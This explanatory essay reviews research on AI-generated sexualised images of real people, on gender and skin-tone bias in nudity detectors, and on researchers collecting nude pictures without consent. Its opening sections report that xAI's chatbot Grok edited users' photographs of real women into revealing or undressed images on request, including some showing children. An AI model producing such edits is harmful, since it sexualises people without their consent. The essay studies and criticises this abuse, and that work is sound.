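Generators that edit photographs can also produce sexualised pictures of real people. In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added image editing to its chatbot Grok on the social platform X. A user could reply to a photograph, ask Grok for a change and get the edited picture in the same public thread. Before that, an abuser had to make the picture with a separate tool and then find somewhere to publish it.

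In late December 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of an undressed woman on a rocket. According to Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, users asked Grok for about 311,000 images in the week before the post and 4.4 million in the week after. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that more than 3 million were sexualised and that at least 23,000 of those showed children. On 9 and 14 January 2026, X announced that only paying subscribers could make pictures through the Grok account, and that it had added technical limits on editing real people into revealing clothing.

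Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied Grok's output after these limits were introduced. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, of which 50,041 contained a generated picture that they could still retrieve. A vision-language model compared each request, source picture and result, and flagged 2,643 conversations. A person then confirmed that in 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user had asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok had supplied it. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

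These figures don't show how well X's limits worked. The January estimate counted all sexualised pictures, while Fontana and colleagues counted requests that people had confirmed, and they have no comparable data from before the limits. Their count may also be low. The model's reported detection rate in a check of 200 conversations implies that it missed one case among the 100 it had not flagged. If 1% of all unflagged conversations were missed cases, there would be about 470 more cases, and the share would be about 4%. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single case.

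The confirmed requests came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. About 81% of the people they targeted appeared to be women. The researchers estimate that nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals, but the model that sorted people into roles was right only 52% of the time.

Most requests went no further than changing the clothes or the pose:

| What the user asked for | Share of cases |
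|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothing or showing more skin | 42.2% |
| A change of pose or angle | 20.2% |
| Different or transparent material | 14.7% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |

One case can appear in several rows. Even the third row includes requests only to unbutton a shirt. A detector that looks for exposed breasts or genitals would pass many of these pictures because they show neither. Qiwei and colleagues add that people have used AI to remove women's hijabs, which involves no nudity in the usual sense.

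Treating swimwear as nudity would catch more of the pictures, but it would also flag ordinary holiday photographs. A bikini picture may be harmless if the woman posted it herself but abusive if a stranger made it from a photograph of her in a coat. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking before publication whether an edit sexualises a real person, using the request, the source picture and the result together. The company that runs the generator can do this, but a platform that receives only the finished picture can't. The judgement is still hard. A human reviewer confirmed only 58% of the conversations that the vision-language model flagged, and the three people who labelled the test sample sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

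Labelling a picture as AI-made doesn't solve the problem either. Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 papers on deepfake defences. Five mentioned sexual images of this kind in passing, and none presented a defence designed for them. Most of the defences are meant to show viewers that a picture is fake. But the woman in it is harmed whether or not viewers believe it, and forums that trade in such pictures already label them as fake.

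### Changes since the Grok episode

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Fontana and colleagues had asked X for data under the same law in late 2025, and X refused.

The US Take It Down Act applies to realistic fakes, but it defines an intimate image by uncovered body parts and sexual acts, so it does not cover a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini. The Sexual Offences Act for England and Wales is broader, because it treats breasts, buttocks and genitals as exposed when only underwear covers them. Britain has passed laws against both making and sharing such pictures.

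*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviewed the federal law and 63 American state laws. Several states make it a crime to create intimate images with AI but do not clearly define who counts as the creator, which could be the user who typed the request, the operator of the app, or the company that trained the model. This ambiguity matters beyond Grok, since people have also used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit ordinary photographs of women to show them in bikinis.

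Specialised "nudify" services, which exist to undress people in photographs, have no reason to filter their output. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites with such tools, which together had more than 40 million visitors a month. All were accessible from Britain on 1 April 2026, and only two checked that users were adults. Companies that distribute these services can still restrict access to them. In March 2026 the institute easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

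It is less clear whether such measures reduce the abuse overall. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people, the models moved to another site. Fontana and colleagues also cite a study that found new American regulation had not reduced activity on three forums where people make these pictures.

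## Who is wrongly flagged

A nudity detector may wrongly flag harmless pictures of one group of people more often than those of another. Researchers call this difference in false positive rates a bias.

A separate objection is that the definition of nudity can single out a group even if the software makes no mistakes. Meta's rule for Instagram covers female nipples but not male ones. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men post topless beach photographs there, a perfect detector for that rule flags all the women's photographs and none of the men's. Its false positive rate is zero for both groups, so changing the result would require a different rule rather than better software.

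The two problems also combine. When a detector mistakes a bikini top for bare skin, the error affects only women, because only their chests are on the list. For this reason, the Oversight Board, in the breast cancer case, expected inaccurate software to restrict women more than men.

### An audit with harmless photographs

Leu and colleagues tested three detectors that others had already used to filter training data or generated pictures: a five-class network like Laborde's, LAION's embedding classifier, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker. They counted a picture as flagged by the first if its "porn" score was above 0.7, and used the same threshold for LAION's classifier. They ran all three on photographs they considered harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive.

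The photographs came from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned pictures that software gathered from the web, and MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes and objects. Annotators had already labeled the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in both, and their apparent age in Conceptual Captions. Leu and colleagues used only photographs in which everyone had the same label, for example all women, which left 11,106 from Conceptual Captions and 11,628 from MSCOCO for the gender comparison. As a control, they used 11,685 random pictures from PASS, a collection without people.

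The false positive rate of LAION's classifier rose from 0.009% on the control pictures to 7.5% on the web photographs, and nearly all of the increase came from pictures of women.

| Detector | No people | Web photographs, women | Web photographs, men | Everyday scenes, women | Everyday scenes, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 0.009% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Five-class network | 0.09% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
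| Stable Diffusion's checker | 1.1% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The paper prints 0.397% as the five-class network's control rate, but the network flagged 10 pictures out of 11,685, which is 0.09%.

On the web photographs, LAION's classifier flagged women about 28 times as often as men, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The five-class network had a gap of only one point but still flagged women about six times as often. On everyday scenes, Stable Diffusion's checker flagged women and men at almost the same rate. This may be because it is the only one of the three that compares pictures with phrases and needs no labelled pictures.

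The women in the flagged photographs were mostly doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Few photographs of men were flagged, and many of those men had features that people associate with femininity or gender nonconformity.

These errors would raise the proportion of men in a training collection. The web photographs included 7,069 pictures of men and 4,037 of women, a ratio of 1.75 to 1. Filtering them with LAION's classifier at this threshold would raise the ratio to about 2.1 to 1. OpenAI found a similar effect in its own data, where its filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions more than that of "man".

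All three detectors wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people in both collections. The gap was largest for LAION's classifier, which wrongly flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people in the web photographs. Leu and colleagues advise caution because the collections contain about eight times as many photographs of lighter-skinned people. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since even the smaller group has 1,048 web photographs, enough to measure a rate of 1.9% to within about a percentage point. But the groups may differ in ways other than skin tone. If a larger share of the lighter-skinned photographs showed women, the gender gap alone would produce a skin-tone gap, and Leu and colleagues can't rule this out because they analyse the two attributes separately. The detectors may also respond less to dark skin in general,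 as the older skin-colour methods did.

Flagging rates also varied with age. LAION's classifier flagged 12.3% of the web photographs of people aged 15 to 29 but only 1.2% of those of younger children. The other two detectors flagged photographs of children most often, and Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1% of them. Many of these pictures showed babies who were naked or wearing only nappies. No detector had its highest rate on people over 64, but there were only 223 photographs of them.

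### What the audit leaves out

Leu and colleagues didn't measure how much real nudity the detectors miss, because they had no reliably labelled collection to test on and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such pictures. As a result, a program that never flagged anything would look even better in the table than the five-class network, which looks best of the detectors tested. The audit also used only one threshold for each detector, so it doesn't show whether LAION's classifier would still have a large gap if its threshold were set to flag as few pictures as the five-class network did.

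The web photographs had also already been filtered. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that when Google built Conceptual Captions, it removed pictures that pornography detectors flagged. If those detectors had the same bias, they would have removed many of the harmless photographs of women that are easiest to misjudge, and the audit would understate the problem.

Clothing could have the opposite effect. If women in web photographs wear swimwear or low necklines more often than men, some of the gap comes from what the pictures show. An auditor could check this by comparing women and men who show equal amounts of skin. *Bias at the End of the Score* has a measure that would work, although it uses it to study image generators. A program marks the areas of body skin, face, clothes and hair, and calculates

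skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair).

Someone whose body skin covers 30% of their visible area has a skin exposure of 0.3. The face counts toward the visible area but not toward body skin, so a close-up portrait doesn't score as highly revealing.

### Faces

Leu and colleagues also made heat maps to see which parts of a picture led to a wrong flag. For the two detectors that use CLIP, they covered random parts of the picture and recorded how much the result changed. In almost every picture, the face had the most influence on LAION's classifier. In one photograph, the map centred on a woman's face although a man next to her was showing much more skin. The five-class network also responded to women's faces, as well as to hands and people eating. Faces had less influence on Stable Diffusion's checker, and the shape of the food often mattered more.

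Leu and colleagues conclude from these maps that a woman's face is a stronger signal to the detectors than a man's naked torso. The maps are examples, so they don't show how often this happens. They show which parts of an image a detector responds to, but not why it associates those parts with nudity.

A likely reason is the mix of pictures in the training data. Suppose 80% of the pornographic pictures include a woman's face, but only 20% of the harmless ones do. A woman's face then multiplies the odds that a picture is pornographic by four. If the rest of the picture suggests a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, the face raises the chance to 50%. Using this pattern makes the detector more accurate on similar data, so ordinary training won't teach it to ignore the face. Adding more harmless pictures of women and more pornographic pictures of men would weaken the pattern.

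### Nudes in art

Many paintings and art photographs do show nudity, so flagging one is a mistake only if the rule allows artistic nudity, as Riccio and colleagues assume.

One study tested NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 and Bumble's Private Detector on nudes from WikiArt and on 143 works that social media platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. Almost 80 artists had given the censored works to Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against such removals. Instagram had removed at least 80 of the works. NudeNet flagged 34.7% of the censored works, OpenNSFW2 47.9% and Private Detector 21.5%, each a larger share than on WikiArt. All three detectors classified 55 of the censored works as safe and five as unsafe. The platforms may use stricter software than these public detectors, or may have rules against the works.

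On WikiArt, NudeNet flagged 8.3% of female nudes and 5.5% of male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged both at nearly the same rate, 35.0% and 35.7%. Of the 81 works that all three detectors flagged, 75 (93%) showed a female body. The 93% figure overstates the bias, because WikiArt has about four times as many female nudes as male ones, so about 80% would show women if the detectors treated both alike.

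The gaps between styles were larger. OpenNSFW2 flagged 51% of the female nudes from before 1800 but only 21% of those made since 2000. All three detectors flagged 11 of the 53 works by the Russian painter Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. An artist whose style resembles the pornography in the training data may therefore have far more work removed than another who paints the same subject.

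Riccio and colleagues tried to correct the detectors by retraining them on WikiArt nudes and pornography from Reddit. All three then correctly classified more than 95% of new pictures from those two sources, but each recognised only around 60% of the censored works as safe. Private Detector's share fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. Two thirds of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, so the detectors may mostly have learned to tell paintings from photographs.

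CLIP was more successful. It compared each picture with five phrases for art, such as "Nude Portraiture", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity". This required no training on nude pictures and classified 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes as safe. But it caught only 82.8% of the pornography, compared with 95.8% for NudeNet. None of the pornographic pictures it missed showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and careful lighting, which people would also find hardest to tell from art.

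### Politicians and pregnant women

Commercial services that label pictures also describe women and men differently, even when everyone is in business clothes. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, ran the official portraits of members of the US Congress through Google Cloud Vision. Women received an average of 5.3 labels about their body and physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men, and 3 labels about occupations, compared with 4.7 for men. More than half of the women but hardly any of the men got the label "hairstyle", although the researchers found women only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair.

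People who checked Google's labels on 9,250 of the politicians' Twitter pictures confirmed that most of the labels were correct. The bias lay in which of the many true labels Google chose, so a measure of false positives would miss it. Google also detected a person in only 75.5% of the women's portraits, compared with 85.8% of the men's. Services from Amazon and Microsoft had similar biases. Amazon labelled some congresswomen "girl" and "kid", though the youngest was 34, and Microsoft labelled some portraits "kitchen".

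Unlike Schwemmer and colleagues, the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested nudity scores, in The Guardian's *‘There is no standard’* (2023). According to the news site Al Bawaba, they ran hundreds of photographs through AI tools, showing men and women in underwear, exercising, or having medical tests that involved partial nudity. The tools rated women as more sexually suggestive than men, especially in pictures showing nipples, pregnant bellies or exercise. Microsoft's tool rated a picture of a pregnant woman's belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence, the website Her Circle reported.

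People disagree about what is suggestive, so it is hard to call any single score wrong. Comparing similar pictures of women and men avoids this difficulty, because a consistent standard should give them similar scores. But the journalists deliberately chose pictures that might confuse the tools, so their results don't show how often an ordinary photograph of a woman gets a high score. The audit by Leu and colleagues is better evidence of that.

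### Whose nakedness counts

Some critics think the bias begins with what researchers decide to look for. In *Training Computers to See Internet Pornography* (2017), Gehl, Moyer-Horner and Yeo review computer science papers on detecting pornography and argue that the field equates pornography with naked women. The papers describe how to find particular parts of women's bodies but include little about male sex organs. Riccio and colleagues cite this work to argue that developers' lack of diversity and their stereotypes about sex make the bias worse.

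Several detectors fit the description. Lienhart and Hauke tuned their filter on pictures of bikini models, and NudeNet has labels for covered female breasts and genitals but none for covered male ones. The criticism applies less well to Jones and Rehg, whose rule included the genitals of both sexes, or to video collections drawn from whole pornographic sites. Those may still show women far more often than men, but that imbalance would come from the pornography people make and watch.

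Studies of image generators differ on whether men's chests count as nudity. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025), which uses NudeNet, counts female breasts but not male chests, while *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts both.

The first study also suggests that methods for removing nudity work better on women's bodies. It tested four altered versions of Stable Diffusion. The one that used ESD reduced NudeNet's detections of female genitalia by 89% and of female breasts by 82%, but of male genitalia by only 50%. The other three also reduced the female categories more. This may be because Stable Diffusion mostly associates nudity with women, so suppressing that association leaves more of the male nudity. NudeNet's mistakes could also account for some of the difference. It found male genitalia in only 1.3% of the original pictures, so a small, constant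 number of false alarms would hide much of the reduction.

A filter can also favour one kind of pornography over another. Since 2012, Google's SafeSearch has required explicit keywords before it shows pornographic results. Monea argues in *The Digital Closet* (2022) that this entrenches the dominance of mainstream heterosexual pornography. An audit of false positives wouldn't detect such an effect, because all the pictures involved are pornographic.

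### Missed pictures and milder thresholds

Loosening the filters would reduce wrongful flags but let through more harmful pictures. Leu and colleagues themselves consider automatic filters necessary. Culture Reframed, a group that campaigns against the harms of pornography, has published an argument that moderation tools already overlook sexual violence against women. Women therefore have reason to fear both kinds of error. A looser filter might spare a woman's holiday photographs but miss a nude picture that her former partner posted.

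Milder actions such as blurring and a higher threshold for removal both reduce the harm of false alarms, but neither eliminates the disparity between women and men. If a higher threshold cut the false positive rates of LAION's classifier by 90% for both groups, it would still wrongly flag about 1.9% of the women and 0.07% of the men. The gap would be much smaller in percentage points, with the same ratio between the two rates.

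A separate threshold for each gender could equalise the rates, but the platform would need software to guess the gender of the people in each picture. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three such programs on 26,400 faces they had generated with Stable Diffusion. The programs misclassified women's faces substantially more often than men's, so some women would get the men's threshold. The platform would also have to decide which threshold to apply to nonbinary people.

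Using several detectors at once can make the problem worse. *MONET* removed a picture if any one of three detectors flagged it, accepting more false positives in return for fewer misses. With the three detectors in Leu and colleagues' audit, this rule would wrongly remove 18.5% to 25% of the web photographs of women and 4% to 5% of the photographs of men, depending on how much the detectors' errors overlap.

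Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide whose judgement of harm to follow. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues asked 637 people from 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 generated pictures along with their prompts. Three hundred pictures were included for sexual content and the rest for violence or bias. Women gave somewhat higher harm scores than men, with a 0.55 probability that a woman would rate a picture as more harmful than a man would, where 0.5 means no difference. The difference between Black and white raters was slightly larger, at 0.57. Individuals disagreed much more than these groups did, with an overall agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. A company that has a few of its staff label pictures could easily end up with an unusual standard.

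### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

Written policies can also reduce wrongful flags by explicitly allowing sport, breastfeeding and swimwear. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which they labelled themselves. Vision-language models flagged roughly half as many posts when given Bluesky's detailed rules instead of only the names of the forbidden categories. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 flagged none of 1,000 posts from news organisations, universities and other verified accounts.

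A random sample of 1,000 posts was harder to classify. Only 27 broke Bluesky's rules, which also cover threats and rudeness. Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others. Shieldstral, the detector Mistral AI built to apply any written policy, flagged 34% of the sample. It did much worse than the general Mistral model it came from, which flagged just under 10%.

Bluesky's own system also missed many unsafe posts. Majumdar and colleagues picked 1,000 posts that it had not labelled but that closely resembled posts it had, and judged 34.6% of them to be unsafe. Most of the models found more than 80% of these unsafe posts. In the random sample, Bluesky's system found only about three of the 27 forbidden posts, but it flagged no permitted posts. Gemini 3.5 found more of the forbidden posts but also raised about 15 false alarms, so even with a detailed policy a platform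 has to trade missed abuse against wrongful flags.

These totals don't show who is wrongly flagged, and Majumdar and colleagues didn't test whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups. They point out that unequal treatment could come from the model, the platform's policy or the earlier decisions that a model receives as examples. Their random sample would be too small for such a test, since 15 false alarms could reveal only a very large gap between women and men.

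Recent tests of chatbots compare the sexes, but they use written requests. *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted prompts about women, men or neither. Gemini accepted one explicit prompt about men 93% of the time and ChatGPT 33%, but Gemini accepted a milder prompt about men 60% of the time and ChatGPT 87%. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), this line of research found that the chatbots restrict sexual and female-specific content more than violent or male-specific content. A chatbot may refuse a request about a woman because of a rule about words, so these results can't show how the same company's software would score her photograph.

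## The consent of the people in the pictures

Making a detector treat women and men more evenly would require more nude training pictures, and more varied ones. Developers usually take such pictures from the web without asking the people in them. In *Nudity detection in AI* (2018), a blogger described an old test collection with no record of its sources. Some of the photographs looked professional and others like stolen selfies. The blogger asked whether the people in them knew their pictures were being used this way and whether they could withdraw.

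### What 153 papers did with nude pictures

Seven years later, Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues (2025), a team from three American universities, reviewed 153 computer science papers to see how researchers obtain and handle these pictures. They published a two-page version of *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* at a conference on AI and ethics in October 2025, and a longer position paper with the same title at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

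McDonald, Qin and colleagues described their search in a 2024 talk, *(Mis)use of Nude Images in Research*. They used six sets of keywords, such as "nudity detection" and "NudeNet", which produced 2,048 results and a list of 364 papers. The 2025 review covers papers from computer science venues that used real nude pictures, not generated ones. Team members read each paper and answered the same questions about it, such as how many nude pictures the researchers had collected. The review gives most of its results as fractions, so the numbers in the last column below are approximate.

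| Practice | Share | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Built a new collection of nude pictures | Almost two-thirds | About 100 |
| Built one and named no source | A fifth of those | About 20 |
| Printed nude pictures as examples | More than half | At least 77 |
| Described labelling by hand | A quarter | About 38 |
| Released the collection publicly | | 5 |
| Discussed the consent of the people shown | None | 0 |

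Researchers who named their sources used Reddit, Google, the message board 4chan and unspecified "public social networks". People often post intimate pictures of others on such platforms without their consent. Some researchers collected abusive material on purpose. One source was a Reddit forum for rape role-play, which Reddit has since banned, and one set of pictures came from "hidden or self cameras". A few researchers used search terms broad enough to bring in pictures of minors.

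Labelling exposes the pictures to more people. In some projects, labellers marked the centres of private parts or named the sexual act in each picture. The papers don't say who the labellers were or what stopped them from keeping copies.

The evidence is strongest on printed pictures, because any reader can see them on the page, and weaker on data handling. Most of the papers mention neither a plan to delete the pictures nor protection against leaks, but some researchers may have had both without writing about them.

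*Responsible AI & Unlearning*, an attendee's notes from a NeurIPS session, adds that the papers used more than 8 million nude pictures in total and that most of the papers appeared in the last five years. The notes garble several names, so they are a weak source for exact figures.

### Voyeurs' pictures in ImageNet

Collections unrelated to nudity contain such pictures too. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, used software to estimate the age and gender of people in ImageNet's photographs and to give each picture an NSFW score. They then used these results to pick out pictures by hand, and listed photographs taken up women's skirts, voyeurs' photographs from beaches, and pictures of exposed private parts.

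Moustafa, Yahoo and Laborde built their detectors from networks trained on ImageNet. These networks had therefore probably learned from some voyeurs' photographs before they were trained on labelled pornography. A few such pictures among 1.2 million would hardly affect a detector's accuracy, but each one shows a woman who did not agree to be photographed. Nudity detection also helped to expose the problem, because Prabhu and Birhane used an NSFW classifier in their search.

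Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), lists how many pictures in each of several large image collections people had consented to. For Open Images, the number is zero out of 9 million. Birhane argues that medicine and psychology developed safeguards for photographs of people over decades, and that computer scientists eroded them once they could take pictures from the web by the million. By this account, nudity researchers followed the usual practice in their field. Arya, Cintaqia and colleagues make a similar point in *(Mis)use of nude images in machine learning research*, but consider nude pictures particularly sensitive because collecting and distributing them without consent is itself a common form of sexual abuse.

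### The argument

The team's argument has three premises:

1. Collecting or sharing someone's intimate pictures without consent is image-based sexual abuse.
2. Researchers who work on nudity detection do both.
3. Their good aims do not change this.

If all three are true, researchers take part in the abuse that many of them want to prevent, and should stop.

The first premise is much easier to defend for sharing than for collecting. McGlynn and Rackley defined image-based sexual abuse by the creation and distribution of images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which reports a survey in several countries, used "taking, creating, or sharing", including threats to share. *Did They Consent to That?* (Qin, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), which shares two co-authors with the review, added the unsolicited sending of intimate images. None of these definitions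 mentions collecting or keeping pictures that someone else has posted. The short version of the 2025 review also defines the abuse by creation, distribution and threats, although its abstract includes collection. The longer position paper makes a narrower main claim, based on distribution.

A researcher who downloads a woman's picture can still wrong her by making a copy that she doesn't know about and can't delete, and using it for a purpose she never considered. Cintaqia and colleagues therefore object to scraping (copying pictures from websites in bulk) even when the woman posted the picture willingly. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, that using people's likeness in ways they didn't agree to harms their dignity. They also mention that South Korea has made it a crime to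 possess sexual deepfakes, so a law can cover keeping a picture as well as sharing it.

The public seems to judge sharing more harshly. In *Defense-in-Depth Against Image Based Sexual Abuse*, Redmiles reports a survey of 315 people about fake sexual videos of real people. More than 90% found creating and sharing them unacceptable, but only about half objected to seeking them out to watch. The comparison is loose, because the survey asked about fakes and a researcher who collects pictures for training is not watching for pleasure. But it suggests that most people would accept the premise about sharing, while the premise about collecting needs more argument.

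McGlynn and Rackley's definition concerns *private* sexual images, so it may not cover sharing a still from a commercial film if the performer agreed to its release. Similarly, under English law, sharing an intimate photograph is not an offence if the person in it consented to an earlier public release, or if the sharer reasonably believes so. Some of the 77 or more papers that print nudes may therefore contain no abuse in this sense. Since none of the 153 papers discusses consent, a reader usually can't tell which ones these are, and the researchers may not have known either.

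### Pictures that anyone could see

If a former partner or a hidden-camera operator put a picture on the web, the woman in it never made it public, and each copy makes it harder to remove. Many researchers would reply that the pictures were already on the public web, but that doesn't show that she consented.

People who post their own nude pictures often choose who sees them. Qin, Hamilton and colleagues interviewed 52 adults in the EU who share intimate pictures by choice, 28 for pleasure and 24 for money. According to Redmiles, they shared with partners, new acquaintances, strangers or paying customers, and used more than 40 platforms. One trans woman opened an account early in her transition and connected mostly with other trans women who had accounts for the same reason. A program that scrapes the platform might also reach her pictures. To keep control, the interviewees set rules, vetted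 recipients, added watermarks and used messages that expire, but none of these stops a researcher's program from copying a picture it can reach.

Using commercial pornography doesn't guarantee that the people in it consented either. Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, downloaded picture collections that people use to generate pornography and found images from Girls Do Porn, a site whose operators were convicted of sex trafficking in US courts. People who use these collections argued that the generated pictures don't show real people and so harm no one, but women whose pictures were in the collections called the practice dehumanising. The collections weren't made for nudity detection, but a developer who downloads training pictures for a detector from commercial sites could easily collect the same films.

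The objection is strongest for performers who control their own publishing and reach as large an audience as they can. But platforms can use a detector trained on their pictures to remove those same performers' posts, and few performers would expect posting a picture to contribute to that.

Some laws require consent even for public pictures. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) cites an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The paper overstates the European rule by treating any picture with a face as biometric data. The GDPR does so only when someone processes the picture by special technical means to identify the person. It also gives extra protection to information about a person's sex life. If nude pictures count as such information, the exception for public information covers only what the person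 shown has clearly made public. A separate exception for research requires safeguards.

### What a good purpose can justify

Detectors do protect people. Platforms need them to find nude pictures that hash matching can't recognise, and phones need them to warn teenagers who are about to send one. Researchers who refuse to collect nude pictures also limit what they can study. Leu and colleagues, for example, left nudity that detectors miss out of their audit.

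Research ethics allows some work without consent. In the United States, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk to people is minimal and the research couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise. The premise that good aims change nothing is therefore too strong as a general rule. Still, a good aim can justify only what the work requires. Training a detector requires nude pictures, but a paper about it doesn't need to print them because, as McDonald and colleagues point out, a drawing or a description would tell readers what they need to know.

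Software sometimes needs examples of abuse to recognise it, which could be used to defend collecting them from abusive forums. But police and other authorised bodies can supply such material, or test software against it, without putting another copy on a university server. The Spanish police did so for research on child abuse images.

Researchers who study image-based abuse have found ways to limit their own contribution to it. Fontana and colleagues had to collect pictures that Grok had altered without consent, and argued that the public benefit outweighed the limited harm. They kept the pictures on their own secure servers, ran every model locally and published none of the images. After X refused them access, they used a method that they admit probably broke its rules. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of undressed pictures on 4chan, also kept its data within the research team.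 Ding and colleagues mapped the whole trade in such pictures from research, news articles and reports, without looking at any of the pictures. They cited these sources instead of the tools themselves, to avoid sending abusers to the tools.

Good intentions alone don't stop pictures from spreading. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020) describes an exhibition that criticised the way researchers use people's photographs, but showed pictures of women from JAFFE, a research collection of facial expressions, without the women's consent. Visitors photographed the pictures, and their photographs spread to Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and news sites. Getty Images offered one for sale that clearly showed the face of a woman who by then had a public career. Lyons needed several days of emails and intercontinental phone calls to have it taken down. The JAFFE pictures showed only faces, but a nude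 picture in a published paper could spread in the same way.

### Checking results without open data

Scientists share data so that others can check their results, and shared collections such as NPDI let researchers compare nudity detectors on the same material.

A ban on public release would hinder research less than it might seem. Of the roughly 100 papers that built new collections, only five made them public, so most results already rest on data that outsiders can't download. NPDI was available on request. Researchers could also keep the pictures on one computer and run other people's detectors there, which would allow a fair comparison without sending anyone a copy.

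Public release also helps people who want to make abusive pictures. Qiwei and colleagues cite a study which found that users of Mr. DeepFakes, a large marketplace for sexual deepfakes, shared links to software whose pages cited 43 academic papers. They add that nude training pictures, often collected without consent, make such tools possible. A collection made for a detector could be used just as well to train a generator.

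Some researchers publish links instead of pictures. *So-Fake* (2025), a collection of real and manipulated social media pictures, does this for posts from X and Instagram and removes items on request. Links give a woman some control, because nobody can download her picture through the link once she deletes the original post. But she has to know about the collection before she can ask for removal, and copies already downloaded remain. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* makes the same criticism of schemes that leave people to track where their pictures have gone.

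Sharing hashes instead of pictures is less safe than it once seemed. Redmiles shows pictures that Hawkes and colleagues reconstructed from perceptual hashes, and warns that AI increasingly threatens the security of such hashes. Organisations that share hashes of intimate pictures therefore need to protect the hashes too.

### Ethics boards and public data

When a university's ethics board has no objection to a dataset, it has often never considered the people in the pictures. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* explains that the rules on research with people class public data as "minimal risk", so researchers commonly collect it without asking for consent.

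*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined requests for custom image models on Civitai, and Indiana University exempted the study from ethics review. To label the requests, the researchers sent OpenAI the URLs of pictures, including NSFW ones for one check. They acknowledge that the data might show real people without their consent. OpenAI's policy ruled out training on the submissions, but the researchers couldn't guarantee that the company kept no copies. They took the risk seriously and chose not to publish personal details, but the exemption meant that no board had to assess that risk.

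*So-Fake* went without ethics review for a different reason. Its only participants were labellers and evaluators, and the researchers judged that work low-risk. They obtained the labellers' consent but did not ask the people in the photographs, whose posts were public. Rules designed for experiments protect the people who take part in them, so they don't cover people whose pictures were scraped.

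*Proposing an Interactive Audit Pipeline for Visual Privacy Research* (2021) asks why research on protecting privacy in pictures should be exempt from the procedures for other studies of living people, when it can involve collecting private pictures of minors and bystanders. Prabhu and Birhane want review to be mandatory for anyone who assembles a large image collection. After finding child abuse images in NudeNet's collection, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked ethics boards to question AI researchers closely about where their data comes from.

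Ethics boards would help only if they knew what to ask. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) notes that they often lack members who understand the risks of large data collections. A board that treated a scraped nude like a public photograph of a street would approve most of the projects in the review.

### Remedies

McDonald and colleagues gave researchers five guidelines in 2024: acknowledge that the data are sensitive, print no examples, don't redistribute the pictures, explain how the team stores and deletes them, and consider whether the work is necessary. If a project only needs to detect nudity, they advise using an existing classifier. The 2025 review also proposes a data trust, an organisation that would hold nude pictures from people who consent and help govern the trust.

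| Remedy | Papers in the review that would have had to change | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Print no examples | More than half | The researchers still hold the pictures |
| Don't redistribute | 5 | The same |
| State storage and deletion | Most | A written plan doesn't show that anyone followed it |
| Use an existing classifier | Up to two-thirds | Somebody trained the classifier on scraped pictures |
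| Use only a data trust | Nearly all | Nobody has built one |

Banning printed examples would prevent the most sharing with the least disruption to research. It would affect more than half of the papers without changing any experiment's results. Banning redistribution would affect only a few papers, but each released collection can contain hundreds of thousands of pictures.

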